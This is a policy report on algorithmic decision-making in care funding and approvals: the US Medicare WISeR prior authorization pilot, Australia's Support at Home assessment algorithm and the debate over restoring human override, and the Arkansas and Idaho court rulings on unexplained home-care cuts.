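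Spending on some of the targeted services varies in ways that are hard to explain by medical need. Medicare spent an average of $143 per person on skin substitutes in Ohio and $674 in Oklahoma, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*. Price differences accounted for part of the gap. Medicare can address high prices by paying less, without reviewing patients' files. National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026) reports that other CMS payment changes are already reducing spending.

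To reduce the danger from delay, CMS also excluded emergency care and services that patients receive only as hospital inpatients, and it tried to avoid including treatments that could not safely wait. The companies must apply Medicare's existing public criteria, so a surgeon can check the requirements before submitting a request.

CMS's best evidence that prior authorization can save money without measurable harm comes from an earlier program that required approval for repeated, nonemergency ambulance trips. Medicare spent less, and evaluators found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. But the regional claims contractors who did the reviewing in that kind of program had no share in the savings, so the result is weak evidence of how companies will behave when they earn money by refusing requests.

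### Who makes the decision

Four Democratic senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, whether CMS should have sent Congress the notice creating WISeR before the notice took effect. Federal agencies must send Congress their rules before they take effect, including procedural rules that substantially affect people outside the agency. GAO addressed the question in a legal decision on May 12, 2026.

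GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026) concluded that the notice was such a rule. Claims contractors still formally approve or deny each claim, but they must follow the review company's decision, so the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the review companies. GAO added that the change could affect claim outcomes because these companies use new technology and earn money by reducing payments.

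The health department, which oversees CMS, had replied that the notice was only guidance, that companies volunteer to take part, and that the coverage criteria remain the same. GAO answered that providers have little choice. They can choose only whether the review happens before or after treatment. Previously, less than 1% of Medicare claims went through manual review.

The department is right that the written criteria are unchanged, but applying them takes judgment, so a different reviewer with a different source of income can reach a different result. The clinician who signs the refusal works for the company or under its direction. The signature shows that a person took part, but the surgeon can get the decision reversed before treatment only by persuading the same company.

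GAO had to decide whether the change could affect providers and patients without waiting for the pilot's results, and it noted that the eventual effects were unclear. It did not find that any company had wrongly refused care, and it did not determine whether software or clinicians were making the companies' decisions.

### Congress and the December deadline

GAO's decision allowed Democrats to force votes on repealing the program. On July 16, the Senate voted 46–50 along party lines against taking up a repeal resolution (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). As of late June, legal challenges had not produced a court order halting the pilot, according to National Law Review.

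Opposition to WISeR has come from Republicans as well as Democrats. On June 9, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved an amendment that would bar federal spending on WISeR or any similar program in traditional Medicare. A comparable amendment cleared committee the year before but was left out of the final law, according to Becker's ASC Review's *Physicians vs. prior authorization*. This year's bill stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap spending law that left the pilot running.

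The stopgap expires on December 11, 2026, but Congress would still have to include the ban in a new law. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, so supporters of a ban may have a better chance next year than this month.

If the pilot continues, CMS may add companies, regions and services. A June 2025 planning document obtained by EFF lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulance transport among the possibilities, and considers including services that would need urgent or emergency approval. The present delays are easier to defend because the pilot excludes urgent care, and adding those services would end that exclusion. A patient who needs an air ambulance cannot wait three days for an answer, let alone resubmit the request.

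## Australia's home care algorithm and the removal of human override

In the WISeR pilot, a company cannot refuse care unless a clinician agrees. Assessors in Australia's Support at Home program have less power than those clinicians. The program, which began on November 1, 2025, under a new Aged Care Act, helps older people stay in their own homes by paying for services such as physiotherapy, cleaning and meal preparation. A trained assessor interviews each applicant, but an algorithm sets the amount of care the government will fund, and the assessor cannot change the result.

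The assessor enters the answers into a digital form, the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm uses them to assign a funding level, and another sets the applicant's priority in the queue. The health department insists the tool is a rules-based algorithm, not AI, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*.

### From answers to a funding level

Assessors have used the tool since July 1, 2024, at first for the programs that came before Support at Home (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) User Guide* (2025)). The process starts with triage, which covers the reason for the assessment, current services, daily function, general health, and wellbeing and safety (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) User guide* (2026)). The full assessment can take up to three hours for someone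 with complex needs. Assessors can use 11 validated instruments, including tests of cognition, mobility and depression.

Talking points that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing prepared in October 2025, and later released under freedom of information law, describe how the algorithm considers the answers in three layers:

1. **Function.** What the applicant can do without help.
2. **Met needs.** How well the applicant's existing help covers what they cannot do.
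3. **Compounding factors.** Anything that makes care more complex than it is for other people with similar function and similar help.

For example, suppose two 84-year-old women cannot shower without help. One has a daughter who comes every morning, and the other lives alone. They look the same in the first layer and different in the second. If the daughter is ill herself, the third layer may pick that up, because it includes a score for the carer. The Aged Care Rules 2025, on the Federal Register of Legislation (2025), list six groups of questions that count as compounding factors:

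- cognition, medical conditions and medicines
- social circumstances
- bladder and bowel control
- the carer's situation
- psychological state
- physical health and frailty

The third layer uses regression equations. A regression equation generally multiplies each score by a weight estimated from earlier cases and adds the results. The tool is therefore partly statistical, although it is rules-based in the sense that it applies fixed criteria and does not learn from each new applicant. The broad definition of AI in NAIC's survey of US insurers might well include it.

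An official wrote in an internal email in October 2025 that the Rules set out the first two layers but not the equations, which is also how the department treats its algorithm for nursing home funding. An applicant who knew every answer and had read the law still could not work out their level. The department published information about the classification algorithm on October 6, 2026. It is not yet clear whether outside experts can use it to reproduce a result, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

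Assessors can also type notes into free-text fields, but the algorithm does not use them. The notes help the assessor write a support plan after the algorithm has set the level. If no question in the tool covers an important fact about an applicant's home or illness, that fact can affect how she spends her funding but not how much she gets.

Each of the eight levels for ongoing care has a quarterly budget, and separate short-term classifications cover needs such as care for people expected to live three months or less (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026)). The ongoing budgets range from A$10,731 a year at level 1 to A$78,106 at level 8. An error of one level raises or lowers an applicant's funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*.

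The same article questions how the developers decided what each set of answers should be worth. Ideally, researchers would assess many people, record the care they received and check whether it produced good outcomes. There is no public evidence that anyone did this. Experts instead estimated how much support a person with given answers would need. The algorithm can reproduce those estimates, but nobody knows how well they match the care people turn out to need.

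### How assessors lost the power to override

Work on the tool began in 2020. In 2022, Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors interviewed actors playing older people. Julia Atkinson, a department official, told a Senate hearing in 2026 that assessors in that trial could override the tool's result (The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*).

A larger trial began in April 2023, and 22 organizations completed 22,002 assessments of real applicants. The department then hired the consulting firm Taylor Fry to judge whether the data were good enough to build a classification system. Taylor Fry stated that its review, which the department released with the talking points, did not cover whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker. Its opinion mainly concerned a system that would operate alongside funding assessments in 2024–25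 without directly determining funding. The firm said it would be prudent to run any such system for a period before funding depended on it.

The reviewers also found little data on some conditions. Fewer than 3% of trial participants, or about 660, completed the scales for incontinence or for depression, probably because few met the criteria for using them. Assessors rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. The trial also fell short of its targets for First Nations people and people from culturally and linguistically diverse backgrounds, according to the Department of Health and Aged Care's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) Live Trial Final Report 2023* (2024). These gaps matter because cognition, continence and psychological state all feed into the third layer, and an assessor's judgment would be most useful for applicants whom the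 data represent poorly.

The Senate hearing was told that the government decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the override. Greg Pugh, another department official, would not name a person responsible and said the decision was "made by government". Rintoul reports in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that officials have also acknowledged that no outsiders were consulted on the final algorithm.

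Assessors learned of the change late. Early departmental guidance had promised them an override function (Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*). In October 2025, about two weeks before the program began, officials drafted a notice about a new edition of the assessment manual. It limited overrides to short-term pathways, such as restorative and end-of-life care, and to residential care when the assessor was not also recommending ongoing home support. Assessors were not to use overrides to move someone between levels, such as from level 3 to level 4.

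The department described this as a clarification based on legal advice. Its talking points cite section 81-10 of the Rules, which sets the criteria for each level. The department reads that section as allowing only the level the algorithm produces. If that reading is right, the government would have to change the Rules, and perhaps the Act, to restore the override, because the department could not do so by rewriting the manual.

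The override button remained in the software, but an assessor who pressed it had to enter a reason. The department planned to monitor how often each organization used the button and to raise improper use when managing the organization's contract. The department promised to be "supportive and educational" at first, but an organization that depends on a government contract still has good reason to tell its assessors not to use the button.

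The June 2026 edition of the manual dropped an instruction to override the algorithm when recommending transition care for people new to the system, but added guidance on returning the tool to the assessor for amendment (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2026)).

### What is left for the assessor to decide

In law, a person still makes the decision. An assessment delegate, who works for the assessment organization, approves the level under powers delegated by the department. At the hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for if the delegate could not change the result. Atkinson answered that the delegate checked whether the assessor had filled in the tool properly. Atkinson described the assessor's decision as running the algorithm and confirming that the answers accurately represent the person.

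An accountable clinician needs authority as well as information and time. The Australian assessor may have spent three hours with the applicant and know exactly why the level is wrong, but nobody in the assessment organization has the authority to set a different one. This is almost the reverse of the problem at naviHealth, where the plaintiffs suspect that physicians could depart from a forecast but seldom did.

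The department has nevertheless pointed to assessors when people complain about results. It told reporters in early 2026 that the algorithm relies on assessors first documenting their advice in the tool. Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, replied that the assessor's input might be right and the output "entirely wrong" (The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*). Either the assessor's answers or the algorithm's weights could be wrong, but assessors control only the answers, so it would be unfair to blame them for a mistake in the weights.

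Removing the override may also shift discretion into the scoring, where it is harder to see. An assessor who thinks a level is too low cannot change it, but can revisit the answers and score the applicant as slightly more frail. There is no direct evidence of how often this happens. If it is common, two assessors will again produce different results for similar people, and the record will show only that the applicant was frail. An override with a written reason would at least show who departed from the algorithm and why. Officials at the hearing could not tell senators how many times delegates had challenged an outcome.

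### The case for consistency

Pugh told the hearing that "the old system wasn't working". Under the previous home care program, people with similar clinical needs could receive very different amounts depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, roughly 20% to 25% of approved packages were at level four, then the highest level, but the share reached 60% in some jurisdictions. Pugh also cited A$4 billion in unspent package funds as a sign that some people had received more than they needed.

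The regional differences are the stronger evidence. Differences in age and health between areas seem unlikely to explain a gap that large. The unspent money is harder to interpret, because people may not spend their budgets if they cannot find anyone to provide the care. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, similarly blamed providers' limited capacity for a more recent underspend of A$1.4 billion (Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*).

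Limited funds also give the department a reason to restrict overrides. If assessors used them mostly to move people up, the same budget would cover fewer of the applicants still waiting.

But a formula can be applied consistently and still be wrong. If it undervalues early dementia, every applicant with early dementia will receive the wrong level of care. Under the old system, some assessors would have noticed. The government has already found one group the tool misjudged. On June 3, 2026, it announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly underrated how urgently they needed care.

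### The Ombudsman's report

In April 2026, Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an inquiry into the tool. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the inquiry, citing the need for human oversight, transparency and review. The Ombudsman's report, published on October 26, concluded that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably.

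Anderson agreed with the department that assessors currently have no legal authority to replace a result, even one they consider clinically inappropriate. But Anderson criticised the department for building such a system when it "did not, and may still not, understand key components" of its own legal framework, as quoted in Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*.

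Anderson found that public information did not adequately describe how answers become results, and said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless the department became more open. A year earlier, the official who described the unpublished equations had written that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could scrutinize it. These statements are compatible because a regression equation is simple enough for experts to check, provided they have access to it.

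The official was commenting on a recommendation from the royal commission into Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly calculated welfare debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* quotes the commission's finding that removing the human element from Robodebt was "a key factor in the harm it did". EconoTimes reports that Anderson found the department had not complied with two of the commission's recommendations on automated decisions. The first was that agencies should tell people in plain language how an automated decision works and how to challenge it, and should publish the algorithm and the rules it applies. The second was that the government should make a body responsible for checking such decisions.

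Critics often compare the home care tool to Robodebt, which sent out debt notices with no human involvement in individual cases. Healthed points out that home care differs because an assessor still interviews every applicant. The difference is smaller than it sounds, since about 24% of assessments take place by telephone and the assessor cannot act on a concern about the result.

Anderson also criticized the department's oversight of assessment organizations. It had not enforced the quality controls in their contracts or verified that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications (UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*). It also made too little use of complaints to detect faults, according to SocialMag's *Aide à domicile*. These findings weaken the department's argument that the assessor's skill protects applicants. If the result depends on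 the assessor's answers, the department needs to know that the assessor is qualified.

The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. Anderson said many outcomes were inappropriate, but complaints cannot show how common they are among all applicants, so Anderson recommended an independent clinical evaluation.

The report made ten recommendations. The most important would change the law to let assessment delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. Others include a full review of the legislation and the rules behind the algorithm, clearer explanations of how to seek a review, and stronger audits.

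The department replied by citing the 22,000 trial assessments in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. Anderson answered that the trials and consultations had concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The 200,000 assessments are useful evidence about how the questions work in practice, but weaker evidence about a system without an override, because assessors completed them before the new restrictions began.

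The department "noted" the recommendation on override but did not accept it, and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases. Ministers said they would consider the report carefully. They had already announced an independent review of both algorithms, due to report in the first half of 2027.

### Review requests and waiting times

An applicant has 28 days from receiving the notice of decision to ask the department for a review. Liao reports that people made 989 requests between the start of the program and early June 2026, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. That is about 141 a month, ten times the earlier rate. But if assessors kept up the previous year's pace of roughly 200,000 assessments, fewer than one applicant in 100 asked for a review.

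The department had finalized 606 of the 989 requests by then:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
| Decision upheld | 92 |
| Applicant withdrew | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not specified | 65 |

The department changed the decision in 22% of all finalized requests, or 59% of those where the reviewer either upheld or changed the decision. At the Senate hearing earlier in the year, the figure was 24 changes among 181 finalized reviews, or 13%. As with the appeals in the nH Predict dispute, none of these percentages is an error rate for all decisions.

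The law forbids anyone to override the algorithm, so reviewers probably made the 132 changes by correcting or updating the answers and obtaining a different result. The Rules also bind the department when it decides a level, so a reviewer who finds every answer accurate would have no obvious basis for changing the level. An applicant can therefore win by showing that the assessor recorded her mobility wrongly, but probably not by showing that the formula gives too little weight to her illness. A reviewer outside the department who had to apply the same Rules would face the same limit.

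Even the first kind of challenge is difficult to prepare, because families often do not know which scores led to the level. US courts have dealt with the same difficulty in cases about home care formulas in Arkansas and Idaho.

Applicants wait both before and after assessment. In October 2025, about 113,150 people were waiting to be assessed, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days (ANAO's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*). As of June 30, 2026, more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages and over 106,000 were waiting for their approved level of help. Head Topics also cites data from earlier in the year that more than 6,400 people had died while waiting for funding.

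The length of this queue depends on how many packages the government releases and how many workers providers can find, but the priority algorithm determines who waits longest. One family told the Ombudsman that their mother, who has a progressive neurological disease and substantial needs, faced a wait of 10 to 11 months. After that long, a successful review could come too late for her to stay at home. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool, long waits, co-payments and rising prices among the settings that are "all too often accelerating decline".

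### Competing plans to restore human judgment

In July 2026 the government announced a pathway for assessors to refer complex cases to the department when the funding does not seem to match a person's needs. The assessor can change what goes into the tool, but the algorithm still sets the funding level. Anderson doubted that this was enough. On October 16, ten days before the Ombudsman's report, the government announced a further review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027.

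The opposition's aged care spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, has introduced a bill that would let qualified assessors change the algorithm's result when, in their clinical judgment, it is wrong. Decision notices would have to explain how the tool was used, and anyone assessed since November 1, 2025 who believes the result was wrong could have a new assessment. A campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, states that the Senate has passed the bill and that the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives.

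A Senate committee made a similar proposal in an interim report in November 2026. Its 19 recommendations included an immediate change to the law to let clinicians override the algorithms during assessments. The committee also asked for a review of what older people pay toward their care (Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026)). Senators from the governing Labor Party reserved their position until the final report, and the committee has extended its inquiry to November 2027.

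| Route | Who could change the result | When | Who could answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | A department reviewer, apparently only by correcting the answers | After the decision, on request | The department, for applying the Rules correctly |
| Exceptional-circumstances review | A reviewer whose powers are not yet clear | After the decision, from January 2027 | The reviewer, if free to depart from the algorithm |
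| Ruston's bill | A qualified assessor | During the assessment | The assessor, for the clinical judgment |
| Senate committee's proposal | A clinician | During the assessment | The clinician, for accepting or changing the result |

Under the present system, the assessor is responsible for the inputs and the department for following the Rules. If the Rules produce a bad result, the government that made them is responsible. Voters can hold ministers to account for that, but an 84-year-old assigned the wrong level of care needs someone who can correct it within a month.

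The January route could provide such a person for a few applicants. Much depends on who can start a review and how the department defines "exceptional". A narrow definition would help people with rare diseases that the formula handles badly, but it would do little for someone with common conditions who is placed one level too low, because the case would not look exceptional. The government may also have to change the Rules before the reviewer can do more than correct the answers.

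An override at the point of assessment would work sooner and would not depend on the applicant noticing a mistake. It would also bring back some of the variation that led the government to remove overrides. Requiring written reasons and publishing each organization's override rate would make that variation visible, and a second clinician could approve large increases. The experiments on diagnosis suggest that the authority to override does not by itself make overrides useful, but these assessors already have facts the algorithm lacks, including everything in the free-text fields.

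Any of these plans to give assessors more power would make their qualifications more important, and the department would have to start checking them. The bill could also lengthen the queue, at least for a time, because everyone assessed during a period of more than a year would have the right to a new assessment if they dispute the result.

### Budgets in the disability scheme

Australia plans to use a similar approach in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for people with disabilities. According to Healthed, the scheme is moving toward computer-guided planning tools that would generate a person's budget after an assessment of support needs, which critics call "robo-planning". As in home care, the tools would turn a person's disability into scores, and the government has not published the weights. Weisenberger (2026), in *The robot decides. The algorithms taking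 charge of our health*, objects that the algorithms in both programs are not accountable for their judgments of what people need. Unlike in home care, the disability scheme's designers can still decide who may override a generated budget before people's support depends on it.

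## Arkansas and Idaho: court rulings on unexplained cuts to home care

Years before Australia's home care algorithm began, two US states were using formulas to make similar decisions. Idaho revised its formula in 2011 and Arkansas introduced one in 2016. People whose care was cut as a result sued, and judges had to decide how much a state must explain about such cuts.

Both programs are part of Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, funded jointly by the federal government and the states. Medicaid covers institutional care for people who need it, but a state can let them waive that care and receive help at home instead, such as an aide who bathes and dresses them. More than five million Americans use these services, and states are under constant pressure to keep the cost below that of a nursing facility, according to *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare* by Osman, Paul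 and Weil (2025) of the research group Upturn.

### Hours in Arkansas, dollars in Idaho

In Arkansas, a state nurse used to decide how many hours of help an applicant received each week. Until 2013 the nurse asked about 30 questions. After that the nurse asked more than 280, from a questionnaire called ArPath, but still chose the hours. In January 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services replaced the nurse's decision with a set of algorithms called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs). The algorithms sorted each applicant into one of 23 groups, according to *ARChoices*, a Legal Aid of Arkansas guide for clients. Each group came with a fixed number of hours, and the nurse could not override the result.

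The department explains in *Court Ordered Information* that CMS had approved the program, ARChoices, on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool to allocate hours. Nearly half the people in the program lost hours. Seven of them later alleged an average cut of 43%. A cut of that size would reduce the old maximum of 56 hours a week to 32, or from eight hours a day to about four and a half.

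Idaho's program serves about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities and uses a formula to calculate a yearly budget for each of them. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), an assessor interviews the participant and usually a relative or guardian, fills in a six-page form and enters the answers in a computer. The software starts with a set figure and adds or subtracts money for each answer, and the assessor has no say in those amounts. For a plaintiff known as K.C., it started at $24,476.75 for 2011–12, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, which made $30,167.94 before it counted her other answers.

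In July 2011 Idaho changed the weights, variables and starting figure in its existing formula, and many budgets fell, according to Midpage (2015). Participants had once been able to ask for a person to reconsider the software's figure, and 62% of the budgets reconsidered this way went up. That rate is high, but like the reversal rate in the nH Predict dispute, it is not an error rate for all budgets. Idaho then abolished this safeguard. Participants could still appeal, and one of two program managers could raise a budget, but only if the participant's "health and safety" required it. Neither the statute nor any regulation defined that phrase. A hearing officer could send a case back for another look but could not change the budget.

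### Arkansas: two kinds of notice

Ethel Jacobs, 90, and Bradley Ledgerwood sued the Arkansas department in federal court in May 2016. In July, Judge D. P. Marshall dismissed Ledgerwood's claims for lack of standing and ordered the department not to reduce Jacobs's care while her case continued. He declined to block the assessment tool for everyone, according to the docket in Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016).

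After a three-day trial, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas (2016) ruled for Jacobs on her claim that the department had not given her adequate notice. It ruled against her claim that the program lacked ascertainable standards, meaning criteria clear enough for people to know what would qualify. It dismissed her complaints about the hearing process without deciding them, so she could have raised them again. Marshall gave his reasons aloud in court, and the written judgment does not include them. On the standards claim, he may have reasoned that a formula that sorts people into fixed groups is a clear standard even if nobody has explained it to them.

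Jacobs had won on notice about her own care. In January 2017, Ledgerwood and six others instead challenged the public notice of the rule in state court. State law requires an agency to tell the public about a proposed rule before adopting it, and the plaintiffs alleged that the department's notice had not mentioned RUGs (Midpage, 2017).

In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the plaintiffs' home care hours. It held that they had shown irreparable harm, that they were likely to win their claim about public notice, and that they did not have to finish their individual appeals first (summarized in Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*). They could therefore challenge the rule itself without first contesting seven separate results.

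On May 14, 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using the formula until it properly adopted a rule. By the end of that week, the department had obtained legislative approval for an emergency rule, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The rule used the same formula, and Griffen held the department in contempt.

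The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reported that a CMS official wrote, in an email filed in court, that the agency "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion" and that Arkansas could not let nurses allocate hours. In Medicare Advantage, however, CMS now requires plans to judge each patient's circumstances.

The Arkansas Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding in April 2019. It held that the department had validly used the state's emergency procedure and so had not violated Griffen's order, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). Two justices dissented. Chief Justice Dan Kemp wrote that the department had presented no evidence to justify an emergency and appeared to have circumvented the order.

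The same month, the Arkansas Supreme Court dismissed the department's appeal against the ban itself as moot, because the department had adopted another new rule and Griffen had lifted the ban (*Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2019). The justices never made a final decision on whether the original public notice was adequate, and the *Ledgerwood* rulings did not settle whether RUGs gave people enough care.

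Arkansas replaced RUGs on January 1, 2019. Under the new system, a nurse from the company Optum asks the questions, an algorithm assigns a tier that determines eligibility, and the department then allocates services through an individual plan. Counsel Stack's *Elder v. Putnam* describes these steps in its account of a later federal lawsuit, which was again about the notices people received.

### Idaho: no reasons and bad data

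Idaho's 2011 notices gave each participant the new budget but did not explain why it had fallen. In 2015 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the government takes away someone's property. Benefits a person already receives count as property. A notice must therefore contain enough detail for the recipient to "prepare a responsive defense". The guarantee binds governments, so people generally cannot bring such a claim against a private insurer.

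In March 2016 Judge B. Lynn Winmill examined the tool itself. Idaho had started with 3,512 participant records from 2009 and 2010. It discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Of the rest, 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems, and one record showed a budget of $24 million. In the end the statistical software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original number. (Winmill put the loss at 66%, apparently counting from the roughly 2,200 records left after the first cull.)

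Idaho argued that the final sample was still statistically significant. Winmill answered that so many known errors suggested there were unknown ones too, and that quality control was poor. A large enough sample can also be unrepresentative, and the state's own analyst found that one region had far fewer records than its size warranted.

State officials estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of participants, or 360 to 540 people, too small a budget. Idaho had never counted them, and it had not recalibrated the tool every year, though it knew it should. Idaho pointed out that the average participant used less than the authorized budget. That is good evidence against a claim that budgets were too low across the board, but some people's budgets could still have been too small.

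Winmill held that the tool's unreliability arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits and so violated due process. The decision does not require a perfect formula. It requires testing, and an appeal process that can catch the errors testing misses. Winmill gave Idaho 90 days to file four plans:

- to let participants see the scoring of their assessments and use it at a hearing
- to find each participant a suitable representative before confirming a cut
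- to define "health and safety" and list the evidence needed to meet that standard
- to improve the tool and test it regularly

The second plan responded to evidence about participants' ability to appeal. Almost 39% had no legal guardian or conservator. A service coordinator testified that almost none of her clients could fill in a request for a hearing, and Idaho did not specifically pay anyone for time spent on an appeal. Many participants could not have used even a clear notice without someone to act on it for them.

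Winmill also rejected the state's third attempt at a new notice, which would have let an assessor check a box to confirm a participant's improvement without disclosing who had reported it. But he also rejected the plaintiffs' argument that budget limits were discriminatory on their face. He postponed deciding whether a cut would put any particular plaintiff at serious risk of having to enter an institution, and told the two sides to agree on how to repair the tool.

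### Three explanations of one result

A state can explain how its formula works in general, which facts produced a particular person's result, or what change would alter that result. Each kind of explanation exposes different errors.

Suppose a formula sets weekly home care hours from two questions. Everyone starts with 10 hours. The first question is how much help the person needs to move from bed to a chair (none, some or total), and each step up adds 12 hours. The second is whether the person lives alone, which adds 6. A woman who needs total help and lives alone should get 10 + 24 + 6 = 40 hours, but her notice lists 28.

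If the state sends her only the rules, she can work out that 28 hours is wrong but not why. If the assessment had 280 questions instead of two, she probably couldn't work out even that. If the state sends her the recorded answers, she sees that the assessor wrote "some" help instead of "total". If it also tells her that "total" would bring her to 40 hours, she knows that the mistake reduces her care by 12 hours a week and that a note from her physical therapist is worth getting.

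| Error | General rules | Her recorded answers | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor enters "some" help instead of "total" | Suggest a mistake but do not locate it | Expose it | Shows that a correction is worth 12 hours |
| Software adds 8 hours per step instead of 12 | Expose it if she also has her answers | Expose it only with the rules | Shows steps of 8 hours, which she can compare with the rules |
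| Formula ignores her feeding tube | Expose it | Suggest it, because the tube is missing | Does not expose it, because the tube cannot affect the result |
| 12 hours is too little for the help involved | Show the figure but not whether it is right | Do not expose it | Does not expose it |

The third kind of explanation can also mislead, because it can describe the formula correctly and still be terrible advice. For example, under the formula, a woman who lives with her sister would gain 6 hours of home care if the sister moved out.

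Idaho's 2011 notices contained none of the three. The due process rulings mainly required the second, an individual explanation of what had changed and how the assessor knew. A partial settlement added the first by giving participants and the public the right to inspect and copy the state's budget models. The written health and safety standards come close to the third. The ACLU of Idaho's *Important Documents* explains that these standards tell participants what they need to show to get a higher budget. However, the standards govern a person's budget review, not the formula.

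One person cannot use any of these explanations to prove that a weight is wrong. She would need data on many other people, the kind the plaintiffs in Idaho used to expose the tool's weaknesses.

### Trade secrets

Idaho at first refused to disclose its budget formula, calling it a trade secret. According to the Associated Press (2016), it later offered to show the plaintiffs the information if they promised to keep it confidential, but they refused. Under those terms, they could have checked their own budgets but not told anyone else what they found. The partial settlement ended the dispute in favor of disclosure.

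Idaho's assessors scored participants' abilities and behavior in the Scales of Independent Behavior–Revised, a copyrighted booklet owned by a private publisher. A difference of a few points could change a participant's budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at their scores but could not copy them or use the booklet at a hearing. An executive of the publisher warned that copying would cost the company money and let people prepare their answers in advance.

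Courts decide what procedures due process requires by weighing the person's interest, the risk of error, the value of a further safeguard, and the government's interest, including cost. Winmill concluded that participants could not prove a scoring error without the booklet, and that this outweighed the harm to the publisher. Idaho could limit that harm by disclosing only the scoring pages, under an order restricting their use.

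The same problem arose with Idaho's replacement, the Supports Intensity Scale. Idaho planned to give participants their ratings and the scoring key, but not the manual that assessors used to determine the ratings. The participants requested the manual only for people notified of a budget cut and offered to have each of them sign a copyright form, but the publisher, the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities, refused.

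In the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023), Magistrate Judge Candy Dale ruled against keeping the assessment manual secret. Dale wrote that without the manual, the assessment "remains a black box" for participants, who could not effectively question an assessor about the ratings. If the parties could not agree on disclosure, independent assessors with access to the manual could help participants and testify for them.

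The publisher's concern about coaching has some merit. Idaho reassesses people every year, so someone who read the manual for one appeal could use it to prepare for the next assessment. But the publisher was already selling the manual on its website, apparently without requiring buyers to certify their qualifications.

But disclosure meant that Idaho had to look for another tool. The publisher had given notice in April 2023, before Dale ruled, that it would not renew its contract, and it offered to return only if the manual was restricted to trained assessors. When the state, its advisers and the plaintiffs' lawyers compared candidate tools, nobody appears to have asked whether participants could see the manual. A state can avoid this problem by settling participants' access to the manual in the contract before it builds a program around another company's product.

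Secrecy is still common elsewhere. Upturn's researchers sent records requests to all 50 states about their home care algorithms and received documents from fewer than half. Four states refused explicitly because of vendors' proprietary interests.

### Appeals, class actions and rule-making

A person who wins an appeal gets her care back, but the formula that cut it stays in use. Osman and colleagues make this objection to policies built around individual rights, and the Idaho figures support it. Correcting 360 to 540 inadequate budgets one at a time, at two to four hours a hearing, would take 720 to 2,160 hours, not counting preparation. Idaho sets budgets annually, so the same formula could produce the same errors a year later.

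Individual lawsuits can have the same limit. After Jacobs won, Legal Aid of Arkansas announced in *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016) that more than 7,000 people could "rest easier". But the judgment gave relief only to Jacobs. She had died by the time Marshall awarded her lawyers their fees in July 2017.

Idaho's participants sued as a class, which let Winmill protect all of them at once. The court's order restored budgets to their pre-July 2011 levels during the case. Under the settlement Winmill approved in January 2017, participants could keep the older budget if it was higher than the tool's figure, until the state had a new tool. For most of the class, this protection has probably mattered more than any ruling about explanations.

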